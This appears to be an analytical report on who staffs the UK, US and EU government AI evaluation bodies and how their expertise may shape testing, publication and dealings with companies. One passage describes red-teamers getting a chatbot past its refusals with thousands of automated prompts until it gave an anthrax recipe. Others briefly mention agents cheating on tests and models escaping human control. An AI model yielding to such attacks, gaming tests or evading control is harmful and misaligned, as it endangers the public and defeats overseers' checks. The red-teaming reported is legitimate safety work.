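# Who staffs government AI evaluation bodies, and how their expertise affects their work

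## What these bodies do and how staffing could affect their work

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models or assesses their risks for a government, whether or not it has enforcement powers. Britain founded the first in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The European Union has its own office, which can fine companies. Staff at these bodies come from machine learning, intelligence agencies, law, the civil service and the social sciences, in proportions that differ between bodies. A body's expertise mix, meaning these proportions, may affect what it tests, what it publishes and how it deals with AI companies. The mix may also matter less than it seems to, because ministers' orders, funding and legal powers affect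 the same things.

### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it does under given conditions. According to NIST's web page for the American testing center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, evaluations are meant to "assess and compare how AI models perform on different tasks". Typically, an evaluator picks a risk, writes tasks that represent it, gives them to the model, scores the results and compares the scores with those of other models or people.

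Britain's AI Security Institute did this for hacking. Its staff tested the cyber skills of closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models (the most capable of their time) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The lag therefore matters to governments because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model.

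ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing to car safety testing. The American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, measures the damage, publishes the data and sets national standards. A crash has a limited number of outcomes worth measuring, whereas a general-purpose model can write malware, give advice about a virus or persuade a voter. Testers have no settled list of what to measure in these models, so someone inside the evaluation body has to choose.

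Before 2023, developers did most of this testing themselves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments realised they had few staff who could examine such systems. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up an institute to test models before their developers release them, which is called pre-deployment testing. In the United States, leading companies promised the Biden administration they would share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. Companies took part in both arrangements voluntarily.

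### The three main bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, transferred it to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister. AISI tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches ways to reduce AI risks. Its research covers cyber misuse, the safeguards developers build into models, whether models behave as their makers intend, how to control them when they don't, how far they can act alone, how they influence people's views, and how society can withstand shocks from AI. It has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth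 more than £1.5 billion. It will receive another £120 million under HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October.

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on developers' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee write that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. It is unclear whether ministers will change this. In October, Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms. By December, the business secretary,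 Jonathan Reynolds, was rejecting calls for a law on independent testing. He argued that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

The US body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now on its third name. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's list of its tasks includes making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assessing foreign adversaries' systems and searching them for back doors, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Its evaluations are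 to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task missing from the British list. The NIST list doesn't give the center power to make a company hand over a model. ABC News puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

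The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act. The Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, the broad models behind chatbots. Those duties applied from August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

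Enforcement is only part of the office's work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units: robotics, health, innovation policy, "societal good", AI safety, and regulation and compliance. Most of the office's staff therefore do something other than test models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission's description gives no budget for the office, so funding can be compared between London and Washington but not with Brussels.

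### Staff, advisers and kinds of background

An advisory panel is a group of outside experts who advise a public body part-time and are not its staff. The UK institute has an advisory board of national security and machine learning figures, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The EU AI Office has a scientific panel of independent experts and, separately, an advisory forum with members from industry, small firms, universities, think tanks and civil society. (The European AI Board, despite its name, consists mainly of representatives of the member states.)

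Counts of expertise need to separate advisory panel members from staff. Staff write and run the tests and draft the results, while panel members comment from outside and the body may or may not take their advice. An evaluation body could have several ethicists advising it but none designing its tests, and a combined count would hide this.

The comparison uses six kinds of background. Technical background means training or work in computing, machine learning, engineering or the natural sciences. Security background means work in intelligence, defence, policing or the protection of computer systems. Legal background means training or work in law. Policy background means work on public decisions in a ministry, political office or think tank. Social science includes economics, psychology, sociology and political science. Ethics means moral philosophy and related work on rights and fairness.

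Some people fit more than one of these categories. In June 2026 the UK institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He counts as both technical and security staff, as does almost any cybersecurity specialist from an intelligence agency. Counting him in only one category makes the other category's share too low, while counting him in both makes the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Either rule is defensible, but studies that use different rules will produce different shares for the same body.

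Job titles also mislead because they don't show what a person studied. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer at that time, had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her title suggests an engineer and her other posts suggest a policy specialist, but none of them establishes what she studied. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and entrepreneur, who fits none of the six kinds. The EU AI Office sorts its staff into technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants, but these categories describe posts, and a policy specialist may have a degree in law or in physics.

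Lists of names also go out of date quickly. Leung had a new post by September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute's directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### How an expertise mix could affect output

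People tend to notice the risks that their work has taught them to look for. A former intelligence analyst who reads about a new model may think first of hostile states, while a labour economist may think first of wages. Evaluation bodies have small staffs and many possible subjects, so a subject may never be proposed if nobody on staff thinks of it. The usual example is sociotechnical questions, which concern how a system affects people and institutions in use as well as how it performs in isolation. An engineer can test a model on coding tasks without meeting any of its users, and so may not think to ask how it affects them.

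A body that has noticed a risk may still lack the skill to test for it. Red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, need members who know how to attack. The UK institute's study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, used large-scale experiments and required skill in designing studies of human behaviour. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. NIST's researchers have written about how they can cheat on tests, and it takes technical skill to tell a cheat from a solution. A body without the right specialist may fall back on tests its staff already know how to build, but it can also get the skill from outside. The UK institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and the US center works with the departments of defense and energy and with the intelligence agencies. The lack of a biologist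 on staff is therefore only weak evidence that no biologist helped write a test.

Professional habits may also affect how staff want to share results. Academics build careers on publication, intelligence officers learn to share only with those who need to know, and a lawyer on an enforcement case will want to keep evidence confidential until the case is over. If an evaluation found that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, people with these backgrounds could disagree on whether to publish the finding in full, publish a summary or send it to a minister. This effect is plausible, but confirming it would require records of actual decisions.

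Staff also bring contacts from earlier jobs. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Former colleagues at AI companies are valuable when a body depends on goodwill for access, but these ties can also make an evaluator slower to criticise. Researchers on regulation call the movement of people between a public body and the companies it examines the "revolving door". They fear it will lead to "capture", in which the body comes to serve the industry's interests or share its outlook. A secondment, a temporary posting from one employer to another, raises the same worry over a shorter period. Close contact with companies is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it could lead to either better or more lenient tests.

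The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attribute the UK institute's work to voluntary cooperation and "its access to talent", and hold that government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. Their argument supports having capable people, but leaves open whether the balance between engineers, lawyers and social scientists makes any difference.

### Rival explanations

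Government orders, as well as staff expertise, can shape a body's work. In October 2026 the British government announced work with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). If the institute later publishes on that subject, a reader who looked only at its staff list might think its security specialists had prompted the work. Two former US government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could change before they reach the public. By then the center had stopped publishing its research, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with its staff's views on openness.

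Money limits the choice of tests. Large experiments with human participants are expensive, and so is the computing time for long runs with agents. A center with $10 million might concentrate on cheaper cyber tasks that a computer can score, and its staff would be mostly technical as a result.

Secrecy leaves gaps in the public record. The US center leads unclassified evaluations, and its publications omit anything that the defense or intelligence agencies test in secret. Some British work reaches ministers before the public. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The prime minister read this out in a session with MPs and told them that he would make the letter public (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Other advice may remain unpublished, so a thin public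 record on a risk is poor evidence that a body ignored it.

A body's legal powers affect its incentives, whoever works there. A body that needs a company's consent to see its next model has a reason to soften what it publishes about that company. The EU AI Office can demand access, so it has less reason to do this. It also needs more lawyers, because a company may challenge a fine in court. So if bodies with many lawyers deal more formally with companies, the cause could be the bodies' legal powers rather than their staff.

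The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that a body's mandate determines both whom it hires and what it works on, which would make the mandate a confounder. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), includes "threats to fundamental rights" as well as cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, models that escape human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The American list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples and does not include rights. Suppose that the EU AI Office hires human rights lawyers and then issues guidance on rights, while the US center hires security researchers and reports on hacking. Staff expertise would match output perfectly in both places even if the staff had no influence on the choice of subject, because the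 mandate had determined both.

### Evidence that could separate them

Comparing the three bodies cannot settle whether staffing affects their work. They also differ in parent department, budget, legal powers and mandate, so there are more possible explanations than cases. Institutes in other countries add cases, but fewer independent ones than their number suggests, because Britain helped set up many of them. A government that copied Britain's hiring plan may also have copied its test plan.

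Change within one body over time is more informative. Staffing is the more likely cause if the staff changes while the mandate, money and leadership's instructions stay the same, and the output then shifts towards the newcomers' field. It is the less likely cause if the mandate changes and the same people turn to new subjects within weeks. But these changes happen together. Between June and November 2026 the UK institute acquired a new parent department, new directors, a promise of more money and a new task from ministers, so comparing its work before and after could not show which of these mattered.

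Where dates are available, they can help show whether a hire influenced a body's research agenda or followed from it. If a body advertises for a biosecurity specialist after its agenda has named biosecurity, that suggests the hire followed the decision. If a specialist arrives first and their subject enters the agenda a year later, that suggests the hire influenced the decision. It is also useful to compare two bodies' tests of the same model. Both the UK institute and the US center have examined GLM-5.2, so any difference in the risks they covered could not come from the model, though it could still come from their mandates or budgets rather than their staff.

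The most direct evidence of how staffing affects these bodies' work would be internal minutes, successive drafts, or testimony from former staff showing who proposed a test, who objected to it and who decided to hold a result back. If a specialist pressed for a test that no instruction required, and the body then ran it, that would be stronger evidence than any correlation between job titles and publications.

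## Staffing records: the British and American institutes

Neither the UK institute nor the US center appears to publish a breakdown of its staff by profession. The available evidence comes from job adverts, official biographies, a British register of exceptional appointments, testimony to Congress and press reports. It shows fairly clearly that both bodies hire mostly technical people. The evidence is much weaker for lawyers, social scientists and ethicists, who may be rare or may have job titles that do not reflect what they studied.

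### The size of the UK institute

The AI Security Institute says on its *About* page that it has "100+ technical staff", but in May 2026 The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put its entire workforce at "roughly 100 employees". Both figures could be right only if the institute had almost nobody in policy, strategy or operations, but it describes teams for all three.

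In June the government advertised for a new director of the AI Security Institute. The advert, *Director AISI*, listed "approximately 200 staff", over 100 of them technical. The institute is unlikely to have doubled in size in a month, so the newspaper's figure probably covers only the technical staff.

Technical staff therefore make up at least half of the institute, but "over 100" is too vague to give an exact share. When the think tank IFP estimated the cost of a larger US center, it assumed six to ten technical staff for every support worker, a ratio it described as in line with the UK institute's. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support workers. The remaining 80 or so people would have to work on policy, national security or delivery, which seems a lot. Either the institute has a large policy side or its technical staff number well over 100.

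"Technical" is also the institute's own label, and it may cover more than engineers. Geoffrey Irving, until recently its chief scientist, described his colleagues as a mixture of "civil service, policy, ML [machine learning], and other sciences". A psychologist who runs experiments there could well count as technical, so the headline figure may include some social scientists.

### The UK institute's leaders and teams

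The institute's best-known people in June 2026 were Beaumont, its interim director, from GCHQ; Leung and Irving, from AI companies; Summerfield, from Oxford; and Hogarth, from investment. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

Three of those five have since left or changed posts. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. Leung gave up her full-time job at the end of September and became vice-chair. By 23 November, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Irving as a former chief scientist.

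The new director, Henry de Zoete, has advised the government on AI, technology and investment, and founded a startup, Look After My Bills. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, is a career civil servant. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he started in the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, and later worked on the COVID-19 taskforce and a programme that housed Ukrainian refugees. He was then head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute, and later set research strategy and led the technical teams as deputy director of its research unit. Counting staff by original profession would classify him as policy, despite his years running research.

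In the June recruitment round, the government planned for two equal leaders and required research expertise of only one. The director would handle policy, national security and operations, and needed either a strong understanding of AI or the ability to acquire one quickly. The advert for the other post, the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, required "a significant body of research work in frontier AI". Whoever held that post would also decide which technical areas the institute concentrated on. Under this plan, a researcher chooses what to test, whatever the mix of professions among the staff. It is unclear who does so in practice. In October the institute was still inviting interest in a research director's post, and in November De Zoete and Burnikell signed its letter to the prime minister as its directors.

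The institute groups several of its research teams under "Risks" or "Solutions". "Risks" includes a team for cyber and autonomous systems and another for chemistry and biology. "Solutions" includes an alignment team, which works on whether models behave as intended, and a red team with separate groups for misuse and alignment. The Human Influence and Core Technology teams are in neither group. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist from Harvard, helps run the red team's misuse group. When New York Times reporters visited, four of its experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. Direct requests failed, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe.

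The misuse group looks for qualifications such as research experience with large language models or publications at leading machine learning conferences, but does not expect every applicant to have both. The institute distinguishes between two technical jobs, research scientist and research engineer. Scientists choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions, so they have more say over what the group studies. Engineers build the systems needed for the experiments.

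The policy, operations and strategy staff come from No. 10 (the prime minister's office), the national security community, startups and large companies. In a 2026 advert for a strategy lead, the AI Security Institute sought a "seasoned Whitehall operator" who could explain technical findings to ministers. The strategy unit also describes itself as a source of "friendly scrutiny" that keeps the institute honest about whether its work has any impact. A policy specialist in that unit could therefore influence which research continues without designing any tests.

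### The US center's staff

NIST lists the center's tasks but publishes no staff list or headcount, so outsiders have to estimate its size. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had more than three times the center's staff. The center therefore employed at most 66 people if that comparison used the British total of about 200, or at most 33 if it used the lower figure of 100.

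The center had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, and IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, with overheads, at about $350,000 a year. Spent entirely on staff at that rate, the money would pay for about 43 people. Cheaper junior staff would raise the number, while computing costs would lower it. The center probably had a few dozen employees in mid-2026 and may have fewer now. ABC News reported in November that it had "experienced departures". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three senior officials but did not name them, so it is unclear which skills the center would lose.

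The American institute has at least six teams, according to its web pages and job adverts. NIST's careers page describes a Frontier Assessment team, which builds large evaluations and briefs the rest of government, and a Partnerships team, which writes guidelines and manages agreements with AI companies and universities. An Agent Security team, an Applied Systems team, a group of cyber experts and a chemical and biological security team are named in job adverts. The Partnerships team does the work closest to law and policy, because managing agreements involves negotiating and administering them, but its members' professions are not public.

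Little public information is available about individual staff. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as head of AI safety, and reports that people in Washington rate the center's technical talent among the best in the city. Andrew Kane was chief of staff in March 2026. The center has no permanent director, and NIST's head is filling in. Biographies of less senior staff contain little detail. NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026) is one sentence long and gives her title (research scientist) and team (Applied Systems), but not her field or previous job.

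The government disclosed more in 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano alongside Adam Russell, Mara Campbell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero. Government Executive (2024) reported that Russell directed an AI research division at the University of Southern California, Campbell came from the Commerce Department, and Reich was a professor of political science at Stanford. The center's early leadership thus included at least one social scientist, but there is no public record of whether its leadership in late 2026 includes any.

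A headcount would miss much of the expertise the center uses. The center chairs a taskforce that brings in experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the energy, defense and homeland security departments, according to slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026). It also has research or data agreements with the think tank RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the AI evaluator METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, among others.

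### Counting the vacancies

Job adverts are a useful but limited way to measure what each body is looking for, as a small count illustrates. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its online jobs board. Four were vacancies: an engineering lead for the Human Influence team, a senior software engineer for chemistry and biology, a workstream lead on risks from AI agents, and a researcher or engineer for the alignment red team. The other four were "expressions of interest", which invite people to come forward for a team or type of work. The sorting below is based on the titles and teams given on the board.

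The US center has no matching snapshot for that day, though its careers page, in a version from the autumn, stated that the Frontier Assessment team was not hiring. The American column instead covers five adverts from different dates, at least one of them open in early February 2026:

- NIST sought a specialist to evaluate how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
- For the Agent Security team, NIST sought research engineers and scientists to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems.
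- NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* invited applications from AI research scientists with expertise in evaluation methods. The government classes this post as "IT Specialist".
- NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* called for a biologist who could design tests and help lead collaborations.
- On the federal jobs site, USAJOBS, the center advertised for technical staff to evaluate American and foreign models and track the state of AI.

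| Background required | UK vacancies, 12 October 2026 | UK expressions of interest, same date | US adverts, various dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical only | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Technical and security | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social science | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Some of these classifications are debatable, and the numbers are so small that one decision changes the percentages a great deal. The British post of workstream lead on "risk modelling and mitigations" might suit a policy analyst, and reclassifying it would turn a quarter of the institute's vacancies into policy jobs. The American Agent Security post is open to people with research experience in adversarial machine learning or experience of dealing with cyber threats to AI, according to a repost of the advert by NIST. It therefore counts as technical, although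 a security specialist could fill it.

The zeros need more careful interpretation than the positive counts. The British zero for policy reflects where the institute advertises, since it recruited its strategy lead and its director through other sites. Vacancies also measure gaps in a workforce rather than its composition, so a body that already has enough lawyers has no reason to advertise for one. On 23 November the institute's careers page showed no open technical roles and a single post for a workplace technology engineer, so the same count on that day would have wrongly suggested that the institute had no interest in AI research.

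The zeros in the American figures have some independent support. In December 2025 the center published an open call for staff, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which was not tied to specific vacancies. It sought software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, biologists, and experts in measuring how AI systems perform in real settings. It named no lawyers, ethicists or policy specialists, though its last line welcomed "other talent with a passion for AI". Some of the planned work would still suit social scientists. The center wanted to study how much AI raises people's productivity, collect users' preferences in field tests, and measure foreign political bias in models. An economist or a psychologist could apply as a measurement expert and would then be counted as technical staff.

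The British institute also sometimes seeks engineers for work on social questions. Its Human Influence team studies how AI affects people's views, yet the team's October vacancy was for an engineering lead. Lawyers are mentioned only in passing. Irving describes good conversations with people in "diplomatic, policy, and legal spheres" across the institute and its parent department, but doesn't specify which of the two employed the lawyers. According to the job advert for a director, the director must ensure that the institute has proper ethics arrangements, but none of the British or American adverts is for an ethicist.

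### Hiring routes

Hiring rules also favour technical staff at both bodies. The British civil service must normally hire through open competition, which is slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute obtained an exception. In 2024 it told the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The commission agreed to "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain types of post without open competition or separate permission for each person. In return, the institute had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired.

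The institute justified the exemption by citing the shortage of AI and technical skills in government. It could not easily have made that case for lawyers or policy analysts, whom the civil service already employs in large numbers. The institute could therefore hire an engineer faster than an ethicist, even if its managers wanted both equally. In its *Response* to a question about appointments since July 2024, DSIT, then the institute's parent department, wrote that many of its recent exceptional appointments were technical staff for the institute.

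The Civil Service Commission's register *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) comes closest to an official staff list. It covers April to September 2025 and lists 15 people at the institute whose pay or grade put them in a senior band. All had 24-month appointments. Seven were software or research engineers, or managed them. Four held research posts: a senior research scientist, a research lead, the head of alignment and a data scientist working on societal resilience. The other four were the head of testing, the chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and a technical engagement lead. None had a legal or ethics title.

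The same register includes 12 lawyers whom the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, borrowed from law firms for five to eight months. This shows that exceptional hiring can bring in lawyers when a public body needs them for casework. The AI institute does not prosecute companies, so the contrast may reflect its powers more than its managers' preferences. The register leaves out junior staff, people hired through open competition and anyone whose name the government kept confidential, a group that could include intelligence specialists.

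Nationality rules widen the difference between the institute's technical and non-technical staff. The institute can hire technical people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's usual nationality requirements, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship.

In the United States, NIST issued several of the center's job adverts under "direct-hire authority", which it uses for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. As in Britain, this favours people with scarce technical skills. But when NIST reposted the cyber advert, it required applicants to hold a current top-secret clearance. Most people who have one work, or recently worked, for the government, the military or a contractor, so the rule would exclude many skilled researchers at universities and AI companies.

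The center also offers places to guest researchers and collaborates with non-profit organisations. The number of guests, who pays them and what they studied are unknown. In a center of a few dozen people, even five or six guests could noticeably change the mix of expertise.

### Pay and whom it attracts

Most of the UK AI Security Institute's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert divides this range into five levels. At the top level, an employee receives a civil service base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base and adds about £21,600. A policy specialist or lawyer on the same base salary without the allowance would earn roughly half as much as an engineer at this level. The advertised salary for the director, who jointly leads the institute,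 started at £100,000, so the director could earn less than the best-paid engineers.

The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington tops out at $195,200, according to IFP, which is almost the same as the British maximum of about $195,000, as converted by The New York Times. A NIST post in San Francisco, *Research EngineerScientist, Agent Security*, offered $121,785 to $197,200. NIST can pay some senior scientists more under special rules, and IFP argues that it will need to do so to compete for research leaders.

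AI companies pay far more. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times. A $2 million package would be about ten times the most either body normally pays. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted the center to recruit such people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service. Some British staff use the same phrase, and the 24-month appointments in the register fit that description.

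The UK institute has hired well despite paying less than industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government, and call its technical staff "its most critical asset". The pay probably favours researchers early in their careers, academics used to university salaries, people who have already made money in industry, and those who care enough about AI risk to accept a pay cut. Career officials like Burnikell make no comparable sacrifice, so the policy staff may feel less strongly about AI risk than the technical staff do.

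Irving's reasons for joining illustrate this kind of selection. He thought safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He had also felt uneasy at AI companies because safety research there can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. Of the many people he consulted, all but one thought the institute was the better choice. His essay is also a recruitment pitch that ends by inviting technical readers to apply, so it is weak evidence about his colleagues' motives. If many of them share his views, however, the institute's engineers could differ from engineers at AI companies in what they think is worth testing, despite having the same training.

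## Staffing records: the EU AI Office and institutes in other countries

At the EU AI Office, lawyers and policy officials work on the same cases as engineers, an arrangement with no obvious equivalent in the British and American staffing records. The European Commission also discloses slightly more about its staff than the British and American governments do. Several other governments have divided the work among universities and existing agencies, so it is hard to tell from an institute's own payroll who tests the models.

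### The EU AI Office's headcount

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered a written question from Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, about how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, she said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, particularly cybersecurity.

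*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports more exact figures from a Commission official in July: 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan gave a figure of 36 for the safety unit that same week. In September, The New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Normal staff turnover could explain these small differences.

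The two units that supervise AI companies therefore had 72 people in July, about half the office. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is roughly the size of each unit. Investigations draw on both units, so 72 is probably the better count, although some of those people also write guidelines and advise member states.

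The technical share is harder to estimate, because "most" of 38 people could mean anything from 20 to 37. If nobody in the regulation unit has a technical background, technical staff make up between 28 and 51 per cent of the two units together. At the UK institute, the share was at least half in June 2026. It was lower in August 2025, when about 90 of the institute's roughly 250 staff, or 36 per cent, were technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is within the range for the two EU units. The EU AI Office looks much less technical than the UK institute mainly when the count includes its robotics, health and innovation staff, who have no British equivalent.

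### Where the staff came from

The Commission planned for the AI Office to have 140 employees, 60 of whom already worked at the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. The first managers also came from inside. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the office, had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and Kilian Gross, the first head of the regulation unit, had coordinated AI policy in the same department (Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) lists the appointments). Sioli, a career policy official, holds doctorates in economics from Southampton and Milan, according to the Innovative Health Initiative's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*.

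The office then recruited to fill the gaps in this inherited workforce. In March 2024 the Commission opened calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants. That summer the European Commission (2024) asked member states to second 20 national experts: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. It did not open general calls for legal and policy officers until December. The office already employed plenty of lawyers, so it advertised for technology specialists first, as might be expected. Counting only its vacancies from early 2024 would have made it look as technical as the British institute.

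The European Commission's December release, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), describes both posts as "social science profiles". Most British or American readers would not call a lawyer a social scientist. If the Commission ever publishes the share of staff with social science profiles, the people counted may mostly have law degrees.

The EU AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in the first two hiring rounds of 2024. Some of its technical recruits have experience that the UK institute would also value. According to Transformer, the safety unit's first member of staff was Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the think tank RAND, followed by Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two people moved the other way in 2025, from the EU office to the UK institute.

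The office has grown more slowly than planned. Kroet reports in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it had 100 staff in May 2025 and intended to reach 140 by the end of that year. By the autumn it had more than 125 and was aiming for about 160. In June 2026 Virkkunen still put the number only at "more than 140". The additional staff did not all go to supervision. In the European Business Review, the German MEP Axel Voss complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act and then seemed to spread them across the office, including its work on international coordination and societal good.

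### The posts planned for 2027

*Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a European Commission recruitment notice from that summer, is the best evidence of the mix of staff the office wants. The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act and mainly in the safety and regulation units. It invites applications from technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

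Some press coverage made this expansion sound further along than it was. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the office as "now expanding" by 38 people. Soares reported that the same 38 posts were a proposal and still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission says its 40 contract posts also depend on that budget, and it reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. It is unclear whether the 38 and the 40 are the same jobs. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan for 53 posts.

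According to the job descriptions, technology specialists would build tests, run them on models and look for possible infringements. Legal officers would investigate the same infringements alongside them in "case teams". Paralegals would research points of law, organise the evidence and watch the deadlines, while operations specialists would track every exchange with the company and chase late replies. An evaluation in Britain or the United States can end with a paper or a briefing, but a case in Brussels may end in a fine that the company challenges in court. The EU could then lose because of a missed deadline or a badly kept file.

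The required experience supports this too. A legal officer with a master's degree needs at least two years' work in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on audits, investigations or compliance work. The European Commission accepts experience gained at an authority or by advising companies subject to the rules. It was separately recruiting a lawyer for the regulation unit, with an August deadline (European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026)).

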